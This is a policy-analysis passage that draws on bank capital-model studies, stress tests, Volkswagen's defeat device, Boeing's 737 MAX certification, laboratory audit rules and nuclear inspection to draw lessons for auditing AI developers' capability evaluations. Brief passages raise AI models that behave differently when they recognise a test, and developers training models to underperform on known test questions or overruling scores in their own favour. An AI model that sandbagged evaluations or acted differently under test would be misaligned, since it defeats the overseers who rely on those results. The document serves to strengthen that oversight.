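| True coverage of the model | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of green (0–4) | Chance of amber (5–9) | Chance of red (10 or more) |
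|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model almost never reaches the red zone, but a model with twice the promised number of exceptions passes 43.9% of the time. Starting the amber zone at four exceptions would cut that rate to 26.2%, but it would also flag 24.2% of sound models. For this reason the Committee rejected a single pass mark. In the amber zone, supervisors should ask the bank for more information about its model before they act.

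Exceptions also make the bank hold more capital. The supervisor multiplies the model's capital requirement by 1.50 in the green zone. The multiplier rises to 1.70 at five exceptions, then to 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92 with each additional exception, and reaches 2.00 in the red zone.

The Committee intended each increase to be roughly large enough to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard, which makes it a weak deterrent. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank whose model has 98% coverage reports about 88% of its true value-at-risk. After five exceptions it has to hold 0.88 × 1.70, or about 1.50, times the true figure, the same as an honest bank. It now holds the right amount of capital, but it keeps whatever it saved before the increase, so the fine F in the previous section's calculation is close to zero. The bank does face other consequences. Supervisors ask questions in the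 amber zone that are expensive to answer, and in extreme cases they can withdraw permission to use the model.

### Trading losses at banks short of capital

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used exceptions to test whether banks understate trading risk when capital is scarce. It drew on 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Exceptions suit this test because taking more risk should not in itself produce more of them. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in a hundred.

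The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter over the whole period, close to the 0.63 expected from a 99% model in a quarter of about 63 trading days. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013, and UBS had 25 exceptions in a single quarter. A supervisor who judged the models on their record in 2006 would have thought them too cautious, shortly before they failed in 2007–2009.

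Begley and colleagues then compared each bank with its own average, after allowing for market-wide changes in each quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in that quarter. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Begley and colleagues estimate that 1.17 extra exceptions correspond to understating value-at-risk by about 20%.

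The backtest would often miss a temporary understatement of that size. Under the bell-curve assumption, a bank that reports 80% of its true value-at-risk has about 97% coverage. It would pass only about one time in eight if it did this for a whole year, but about two times in three if it did so for one quarter and used a sound model for the rest of the year.

None of this establishes intent, because being unprepared for the financial crisis could explain both the low equity and the exceptions. An unprepared bank would lose money and have an out-of-date model. The result held when Begley and colleagues left out 2007, when many models were out of date, and when they allowed for each bank's recent exceptions. But when they left out the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero in the version with full controls.

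A more direct test of motive compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and amber zones. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year in the green zone if it is careful. A bank with four to eight expects to end up in amber anyway, so it has less to lose from another one. Banks with four to eight exceptions averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, while banks with three or fewer averaged 0.28. Among banks with two to seven exceptions, the averages on either side of the boundary were 2.48 and 0.50.

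A bank with many recent exceptions may just have a worse model. Begley and colleagues reply that model quality is unlikely to change suddenly at this boundary, and they found no similar jump at other boundaries they tried. This makes deliberate understatement more plausible, but the group above the boundary had only 24 observations, too few to settle the matter. The study is good evidence that weak banks' models failed more often in the crisis, fair evidence that incentives contributed, and little evidence about ordinary years.

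A bank can also lower its risk estimate without falsifying anything. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank used. Banks with low equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible by itself, so an examiner who checks only whether a method is acceptable will miss the pattern. AI developers have similar freedom in choosing how many attempts to give a model or which experts to put on a panel.

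### Different estimates for the same borrower

Loans offer a better way to separate incentives from honest differences, because several banks often lend to the same company. Behn and colleagues used Germany's gradual approval of banks' credit models as something close to an experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted their own models. During the changeover, they estimated default probabilities for all their portfolios, but the estimates affected capital only in the portfolios that supervisors had approved. A company's probability of defaulting next year is the same whichever bank estimates it, so estimates for the same company should have been similar.

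Banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where the estimates affected capital requirements. Correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The loans with the lower estimates were not safer. Between 2008 and 2012, banks estimated an average default probability of 1.8% for loans in approved portfolios, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. For portfolios still waiting for approval, the average estimate was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of the loans defaulted each year. So the same banks could produce adequate or even cautious estimates when those estimates did not yet affect their capital requirements.

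Banks underestimated default risk most where doing so reduced their capital requirements most. Under the regulators' formula, slightly lowering an already low risk estimate greatly reduces the requirement. Behn and colleagues sorted 237,985 loans from approved portfolios into four equal groups by estimated risk. In the group rated safest, banks predicted that 0.06% would default and 0.53% did, nearly nine times as many. In the group rated riskiest, the default rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

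The interest rates come closest to showing that the banks knew they were underreporting risk. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans in approved portfolios and 7.9% on the others, and the difference also appeared between loans to the same company in the same period. The staff who set the rates were apparently charging for risk that the bank left out of its report. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from company accounts and could do so for only a small part of their sample, but their other results were similar in that part.

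Other findings suggest that banks did not simply falsify their estimates. The estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when a portfolio won approval, and the largest errors were in loans that banks made after the reform. Loan officers may have left unfavourable impressions out of the ratings for these new loans, which had no older figure for comparison. The errors may also have been unintentional. The lender with the most optimistic view of a company tends to win its business, so a bank can end up with borrowers that its model rates too highly. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, but they show that the estimates got worse once capital requirements depended on them, which is a problem for a supervisor whatever the explanation.

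Banks with permission to estimate more of the inputs to the formula themselves, including how much they would lose after a default, had lower risk weights and higher losses. More freedom therefore seems to have made matters worse, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that rigid rules kept banks from updating approved models quickly enough.

The German supervisors had hundreds of models to check and examined them one at a time, so each check covered too few defaults to prove that a model was biased. They also did not see the interest rates. The researchers could see the pattern because they had all the loans in one dataset.

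Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loan. US supervisors collect information on large loans that several banks share, and since 2009 they have required the biggest banks to report their own risk estimates every quarter. The study covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos took the median estimate as a benchmark and measured how far each bank's estimate was from it.

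Banks with less capital reported less risk. Their estimates of default probability were up to one percentage point lower than those of banks with high capital, and the average estimate was only about 2.5%. Plosser and Santos calculated that this could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%. A presentation of the research, also called *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, gives a maximum of 20%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), kept the main finding.

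A bank with a relaxed attitude to risk might hold little capital and also sincerely think well of its borrowers. Plosser and Santos dealt with this partly by comparing each bank with itself at different times, and found that its risk estimates were lower when its capital was lower. The bias was also greater for loans that made up more of a bank's portfolio and for loans to private companies, which outsiders find harder to assess. A generally optimistic bank would have no obvious reason to be more optimistic about those loans. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that the estimates left out information the lenders had.

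This is stronger evidence of a motive than the trading study offers, but it has a different weakness. Comparing banks with the median can identify an unusual bank but can't establish which bank is right. If all 15 banks had understated the risk by half, the comparison would not have revealed it. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks may report what they expect the others to report if they know supervisors will compare them.

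*The manipulation of basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) covered many more countries in less detail. It followed 115 banks in 21 countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell as a share of total assets once supervisors approved a bank's models. Mariathasan and Merrouche's VoxEU summary, *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, gives the period as 2004 to 2010 and reports that the fall was especially common among weakly capitalised banks.

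Some fall was to be expected, since Basel II was meant to replace crude weights with accurate ones and reward banks for safer lending. Mariathasan and Merrouche allowed for the types of assets that banks held and concluded that better measurement alone could not explain the change. A ratio for a whole bank is still weak evidence of intent, because it does not show whether any particular loan received the wrong weight. The study's main value is its breadth, which makes it less likely that the other results are peculiar to German or American banks.

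### What inspectors found in approved models

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, checked banks' models much more intensively between 2016 and 2020. In its Targeted Review of Internal Models, it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to Finadium. The ECB wanted to ensure that models followed the rules and that their results differed only where the risks did.

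The ECB (2021) identified more than 5,000 problems, an average of about 25 per investigation, and ordered the banks to correct them by set deadlines. The corrections raised risk-weighted assets for the models it investigated by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need €22 billion more capital. *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks* reported that the banks' main capital ratio fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points. Only a small part of the increase in risk-weighted assets came from trading. *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models* reported that more than a quarter of those flaws were of high severity, but correcting them added just €11 billion to risk-weighted assets.

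Banks were already using these models to set their capital, which they could do only with supervisors' approval. Many errors had therefore remained after approval and annual validation, and supervisors found them by reviewing the models again with more people and more time.

We can't tell from the ECB's figures how many of the errors were deliberate. If they had all been random, the corrections should have roughly cancelled out, so the 12% increase suggests that the models tended to underestimate risk. But some of the increase may come from the ECB's own caution, because inspectors have more reason to look for understated risk than for overstated risk, and a supervisor who doubts a model may ask for an extra margin of safety.

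Andrea Enria, who chaired the ECB's supervisory board, said in the ECB's announcement that the review confirmed banks across a large area could use models consistently. That conclusion seems fair for banks under this much scrutiny. He also called the review the ECB's biggest project ever, and few supervisors would have the resources to repeat it often.

### The output floor

A floor limits the damage from errors that nobody finds. Under the Basel Committee's output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard formula. If the standard formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, defends the floor by arguing that risk weights vary between banks partly for reasons other than real differences in their loans.

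The floor can make a bank with unusually safe loans hold more capital than it needs, and it misses moderate understatement of risk. A German bank whose honest figure was close to the standard one could have understated its risk by as much as Behn and colleagues found for a typical borrower and still stayed well above the floor.

Governments are still arguing about the floor. *Europe's next chore* reports that American negotiators insisted on one in 2017. Most of the new Basel rules have applied in the EU since 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and planned to start applying them in January 2027. The EU and Britain were both expected to finish phasing in the floor by January 2030, according to A&O Shearman's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. Banks have asked the European Commission to weaken the floor.

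The United States has been stricter with its largest banks. They calculate their capital requirements with both the standard approach and their own models and must meet the higher result, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital recalibration* explains. In March 2026, US agencies proposed removing most of the modelling for credit risk. They would keep models for trading, but without an output floor, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026). The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 for the proposals, and the agencies took comments until 18 June, according to Freshfields' *Basel III endgame take two*.

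European banks cite the American plan as a reason to relax their own floor. CEPS replies that the plan sets no such precedent, because a country that stops using most credit models has less need for a floor. This argument is good for loans but weaker for trading, where American banks would keep their models.

### What carries over to AI

Dangerous capabilities produce no daily record of losses, so a regulator cannot backtest a developer's finding about them. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophic attack, when the true chance is 5%. The probability of ten years without an attack would be 60%, compared with 90% if the estimate were correct. Ten years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence for the developer's estimate, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

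Banks have a milder version of this problem with borrowers who rarely default. Jens Weidmann, then president of Germany's central bank, said in 2014 that it was hard to assess the probability of default for such loans. The German estimates were least accurate for the borrowers that banks considered safest, although the banks also had the most to gain from low estimates there. We should expect the same combination in AI. Findings about biological weapons are among those with the fewest outcomes to check them against, and developers also have the weakest commercial reason to make them accurate.

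Developers could still backtest predictions about more frequent events. A company can predict how often users will get past a safeguard, or how often its agents will disobey an instruction, and then count the actual cases. A good record on such predictions would show some competence at forecasting, but it would not validate a finding about weapons. The banks' trading models had several years of very good results by 2006, shortly before the financial crisis.

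Comparing firms on identical material transfers to AI much more directly. A regulator could have several developers test the same AI model for the same capability, much as US supervisors collect several banks' estimates for one loan. If one company's methods consistently produced lower scores, examiners would know which company to investigate first, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. Like the comparison by Plosser and Santos, this one would miss a weakness that all the firms shared, since developers that all used weak elicitation would agree with one another. Adding a result from a well-equipped government team would help reveal such a weakness.

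Behn and colleagues learned most about what the German banks knew from the banks' interest rates, which the banks used to make money and did not have to send to the supervisor. An examiner could make a similar check on an AI developer, which also judges its models for commercial purposes. The developer tells pharmaceutical companies how much a model can speed up their research, and it decides how much of its own scientific work to hand over to the model. If it rates the model as much more capable in those judgements than in its finding on biological weapons, there may be a good explanation, but the examiner should ask for it. To make the comparison, the examiner needs access to sales material and product decisions as well as safety reports.

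The bank studies also suggest when regulators should pay the most attention. The trading models failed most often at banks that were short of capital in a crisis. A developer is probably under the most pressure when a rival has just released a better model or investors are waiting for a launch, so regulators should examine borderline findings from those periods more closely.

Regulators will not be able to show bias in AI findings with the statistical methods that worked for loans. Behn and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of estimates from 45 banks. The United States has only three to six frontier developers, each with a few major findings a year, so even a strong bias could take many years to detect. Examiners will have to judge each finding on the evidence behind it, as the ECB's inspectors did with individual models.

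## Case histories: supervision in finance, aviation, cars, laboratories and nuclear power

Official inquiries often record what information examiners had when they missed a problem, which loan statistics do not. Governments have investigated failures of oversight in banking, aviation, car manufacturing, toxicology and nuclear power. In many of these cases, officials checked one thing carefully and accepted the firm's word on another.

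### Tests that firms know in advance

A stress test calculates whether a financial firm would survive a severe shock, under a scenario that a supervisor sets. In 1992 Congress ordered one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies at the centre of US mortgage finance, and created an agency, OFHEO, to run it. Every quarter, OFHEO put the companies' current mortgages through its own model of defaults and early repayments, and calculated how much capital each company would need to survive ten bad years. It relied on the companies for mortgage data and accounts. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, up to June 2008. That September the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

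OFHEO had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, although lending practices had changed greatly. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted. Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. With fresh data and a few extra variables, such as credit scores, that part would have revealed a capital shortage a year earlier.

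The scenario was also too mild. It had house prices rising for the first ten quarters and then falling 11% from their peak, but they actually fell 18%. The better model, run with the true price path, would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. That calculation relies on hindsight, and Frame and colleagues accept that a test is not necessarily bad because its scenario turns out too mild. The outdated model is harder to excuse, because OFHEO could have updated it with existing data.

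One possible reason it didn't is that the law required OFHEO to disclose the whole test. The agency had published every scenario, equation and parameter in the Federal Register, and any important change would have required a new rule-making process. But change was possible, since the agency issued technical amendments in December 2006.

Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, cites this episode as a warning about the Federal Reserve's stress tests of large banks. Barr is a Fed governor who was at the Treasury when the tests began in 2009. Investors then did not believe what banks said about their losses. Officials set a scenario worse than forecasters expected, questioned the banks' data and assumptions, and published a result for each of 19 institutions. Ten had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of those found the money privately within six months.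 This is one of the few clear successes on record, though it was not due to the test alone, because the government had also offered public money to banks that could not raise their own.

The Fed has since relied mostly on its own models, using detailed data from the banks. Since 2020 the results have helped set each bank's capital requirement. The Fed published its scenarios and described its methods but kept the details of the models secret, and some banks gamed the test anyway. In the late 2010s they bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Renewing them in a real downturn would have been prohibitively expensive. Barr says supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

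In December 2024 the banks' trade associations sued the Fed over the secrecy. The following October, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish each model's equations, variables and coefficients, and to invite public comments every year. Its head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, said the reform would "finally close the book on an opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*).

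Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, made ten objections. He expected the Fed's models to become outdated, since every revision would need a public review. Banks would complain about errors that cost them capital and keep quiet about errors in their favour. They could also buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate. And they might neglect their own risk models and copy the Fed's, which would leave the whole industry missing the same risks.

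Barr also objected to the new models. He said the models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would use the industry's own estimates.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing stress-test requirements until 2027, when it could use models that took account of comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, calling the decision the stagnation he had predicted. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that banks lost less capital under the June test than in any year since the 2020 reform. Either safer banks or a milder scenario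 could explain that result, and Barr had described the scenario proposed for 2026 as mild by past standards.

The board adopted the final rules in September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Starting in 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two latest results. It expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*). The trade groups dropped their case on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

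The banks' complaint was reasonable, because a secret model can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing, and a company has some right to know how officials arrived at a number that costs it billions. But the hedges suggest Barr is right about gaming, since banks gamed the test with only partial knowledge of it. Nobody will know how much the new disclosure weakens the test until banks have had a few years to adapt, and perhaps not until the next recession.

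Barr would have avoided the dilemma by separating the test from capital requirements. The Fed would have raised the ordinary requirements to compensate and used the test to look for weaknesses. This would have removed the legal argument for publishing the models. An AI regulator could similarly publish the standard of evidence it expects, keep its own test questions secret, and respond to a bad result with an investigation instead of an automatic penalty. Secrecy probably matters more for AI than for banks. A bank has to buy or sell something to exploit a published model, while a developer could train its model to do badly on the known questions and leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

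Volkswagen designed its cars to recognise the official test. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. They relied on manufacturers for most of the results and for a list of any software that altered the emission controls. Volkswagen left one program off the list. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015, the software used steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested. On the road it weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

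Repeating the official test would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating software. Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, found the gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2013 by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. California's regulator then spent more than a year asking for an explanation, while Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. The company confessed only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. Europe had less excuse for missing the fraud. A European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that the European Commission's research centre had measured large gaps between the two kinds of emissions years earlier, but that no authority had looked for cheating software.

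AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if no engineer intended it. An auditor should therefore compare test results with records of ordinary use.

### Examiners whom the firm pays

Before 2008, investors and regulators relied heavily on credit rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The bond's issuer paid for the rating. For bonds backed by mortgages, the agencies used statistical models to examine the deal's structure but relied on the issuer for facts about the loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those that received the top rating in 2006, 83% later lost it.

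The Commission blamed the agencies' pursuit of market share and pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also faulty models and too few staff. Honest agencies with the same models would have made many of the same mistakes. A 2012 study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang of 916 bonds backed by pools of other debt provides better evidence of bias. It found that a leading agency had often given its top rating to a larger share of a deal than its own main model supported. These adjustments tended to be largest for the deals that did worst in the model, and deals with large adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

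This matters for AI because developers also use expert judgement to overrule test scores, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. That can be sensible in a single case, but it would be much harder to defend if an auditor found, over several years of findings, that the developer always overruled the tests in the direction convenient for itself.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter how auditors are assigned, paid and checked. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories. For those factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the unreformed half, auditors reported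 a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Because the reform changed several things at once, we don't know whether the payment or the repeat measurements had more effect. The evidence is still unusually strong, because the auditors came from the same profession and the two groups of factories differed only by chance.

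Boeing's case is more extreme because the company employed the examiners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows aircraft makers' staff to do much of its certification work. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who checked designs on the agency's behalf. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

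Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

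The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report describes a mistake that could easily happen in AI testing. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf knew about this result, but none of them told the agency. The report also cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

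Delegation by itself is a weak explanation for the crashes, because American aviation had become very safe while the FAA delegated much of its work. The FAA also has little choice but to delegate, since it could not hire enough engineers to do everything itself. Its more specific error was to delegate judgement about a new feature before understanding it. The delegates also answered to Boeing's managers. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve delegates and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI supervisor that relied on a developer's internal audit team would need similar powers and would have to examine unfamiliar tests itself.

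### How regulators learned to audit laboratories

The closest precedent for auditing an AI evaluation comes from toxicology, where companies also test their own products for danger or pay others to do so. Until the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined the reports companies submitted and trusted their accounts of how the laboratory had done the work. Industrial Bio-Test, a contract laboratory in Illinois, ran a large share of the country's animal tests for drugs and pesticides.

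In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA scientist, became suspicious of a laboratory's rat study and asked for the original records. An unexplained abbreviation in the records turned out to mean that animals had been too badly decomposed to examine, yet the laboratory had reported results for those animals. Regulators then audited other studies by the laboratory and found roughly seven in ten of them invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three of its former executives of fraud. FDA investigators also found serious faults in animal studies at the drug company G.D. Searle, which did much of its testing in-house, as AI developers do.

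The FDA's Good Laboratory Practice rules took effect in 1979. They govern how a laboratory conducts and records a study, while other rules govern the choice of study. Every study needs a written protocol, approved before work starts, and one named scientist responsible for the study. The laboratory must record and explain any departure from the protocol, keep the raw data and specimens, and maintain a master schedule of its current studies. A quality assurance unit, whose members may not work on the studies they check, inspects the work and reports to management. FDA inspectors visit laboratories and compare final reports with raw data, and the agency can disqualify a laboratory.

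Two of these requirements would let outsiders settle questions about AI evaluations that they cannot settle now. A dated protocol would show whether Anthropic chose its four disqualifying weaknesses before it saw Mythos 5.1's results. A master schedule would make it difficult to run five evaluations and report only three. Both would add little expense for a software company that already logs nearly everything.

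FDA inspectors check that the quality assurance unit exists and does its inspections. They do not normally ask to read its findings, which they leave confidential so that staff will write candidly. This is a useful compromise, although a regulator who suspected fraud would want an exception.

Good Laboratory Practice has not eliminated fraud. In the early 1990s, investigators caught Craven Laboratories in Texas falsifying tests for pesticide residues. A more basic limitation is that a laboratory can follow every rule and still run an insensitive test. In 2009, scientists led by John Peterson Myers argued that regulators assessing bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, had given too much weight to compliant studies whose outdated methods were unlikely to detect harm.

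Toxicologists can reduce this problem with a positive control, a substance already known to cause the effect. If the test misses that effect, a negative result for a new substance shouldn't be trusted. An AI auditor could do something similar by training a model to have a known capability but refuse requests to use it, then checking whether the developer's testers can bring it out.

### When officials were already inside

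Access to records does not help much if officials fail to act on them. Silicon Valley Bank is the best-documented example, because the Federal Reserve published many of its confidential letters to the bank after the collapse in March 2023. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years by taking deposits from technology companies. Of those deposits, 94% were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. It also had no chief risk officer for most of its final year.

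Supervisors examined how the bank managed its risks and relied on its own models for much of the rest. Tarullo concludes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that they focused almost entirely on how the bank managed its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors on demand) and too little on how bad its position had become. When the bank's models gave unfavourable results, it changed their assumptions and carried on as before. Supervisors knew this but took no quick or tough action. In July 2022 the bank also failed to hold the reserve of liquid assets that its own stress test required. Supervisors seem to have accepted management's argument that the shortfall was merely "operational".

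On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. The Fed's own review counted 31 open supervisory warnings at the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors underestimated how serious the problems were and were slow to follow up on those they had identified. Tarullo, a former Fed governor, could not tell from the reports how much of the delay came from supervisors' patience and how much from senior officials' demands for more evidence.

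An AI auditor could easily repeat this mistake. A developer might have an excellent procedure for reviewing borderline results and still have a model that is already over the threshold. A developer that responds to an alarming score by revising the scoring is doing what Silicon Valley Bank did. Developers can have honest reasons to revise a test, but the auditor should see the result under both versions.

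The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further than bank supervisors by stationing inspectors permanently at power plants. It began doing so in the late 1970s and extended the programme to every site after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each site now normally has at least two resident inspectors. They walk through the plant, read its logs, sit in on meetings and watch maintenance. But they depend on the company for information about the condition of parts that nobody can reach while the reactor is running.

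At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors on site throughout. Its inspector general later found that inspectors had known of a report about boric acid on the lid during a refuelling shutdown in 2000 but had not grasped its importance.

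In autumn 2001, headquarters staff worried about cracks at similar reactors drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for inspection by the end of the year, but the Commission let the plant run until mid-February. The inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the company expense. The company had also given the Commission inaccurate information about its past inspections. Although the resident inspectors had missed a clue, the officials who agreed to the delay worked hundreds of miles from the plant.

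Tarullo thinks failures like the one at Silicon Valley Bank will recur under any administration, partly because of staffing. The Fed's dedicated bank teams have 15 to 20 people, compared with two inspectors at a nuclear site, but the largest banks have grown much faster than the Fed's supervisory staff. Between 1999 and 2024, the assets of the five largest US bank holding companies grew from $2.3 trillion to $13.2 trillion, more than tripling after inflation. The Fed's total supervisory staff grew only from 2,448 in 2001 to about 3,700 in 2022, and in 2025 the Fed announced a 30% cut.

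Tarullo also says that senior officials at the agencies can't easily observe whether an examiner has used good judgement, so they impose procedures and reviews. The procedures discourage examiners from using judgement, and the bank gets pointless demands for paperwork while its real weaknesses go unnoticed. Tarullo expects modest reforms to help only a little and suspects that AI tools may eventually be the best remedy. That would be awkward for an AI regulator, since the best tools would probably come from the companies it examines.

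Tarullo gives a good example of why supervisors need access to the inside of a bank. Early international capital rules required no capital for credit lines of up to a year, so banks offered many lines lasting just under a year. After the 2008 crisis, regulators introduced charges for all committed credit lines. Some banks now reportedly offer "uncommitted" lines with an informal promise to honour them. Banks don't formally report those lines to regulators, so only a supervisor with access to the bank could discover the practice.

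### Capture and its remedies

Overseers are captured when they come to favour the firms they oversee or share their outlook. This is a particular danger in supervision because officials have wide discretion, spend years with the same people and keep most of what they learn confidential.

Money is the most obvious cause. In 2002 the government's lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington retired and went to work for the bank. A Senate investigation in 2004 found that he had acted more like an advocate for Riggs than like an independent regulator while the bank mishandled accounts belonging to the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Congress responded by barring senior examiners, for one year after they leave, from working for a bank they had supervised.

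Across the industry, the evidence that examiners go easy on banks to win jobs is weaker than the Riggs case suggests. In 2014, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more US bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency. Banks may want people who understand strict rules, but that would still give regulators a reason to make the rules complicated.

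The same three researchers and Sumit Agarwal measured leniency by comparing federal and state examiners who took turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The state examiners' leniency seemed to come from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. The researchers found no sign that hopes of a bank job explained it. An AI regulator with a mission to promote the national industry would face a similar temptation to be lenient.

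Officials can also come to think like the people they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors and softened their findings to reach consensus. One person told him that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks. These are impressions formed in hindsight, but they come from insiders and were not meant for publication.

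AI may be more exposed to this than banking. Many people qualified to supervise a developer have worked for one or have friends who do, and they share the staff's interests and much of their outlook. They may also admire the company for taking the danger seriously. An examiner who believes the developer's safety team is full of good people will find it hard to tell them their test is useless.

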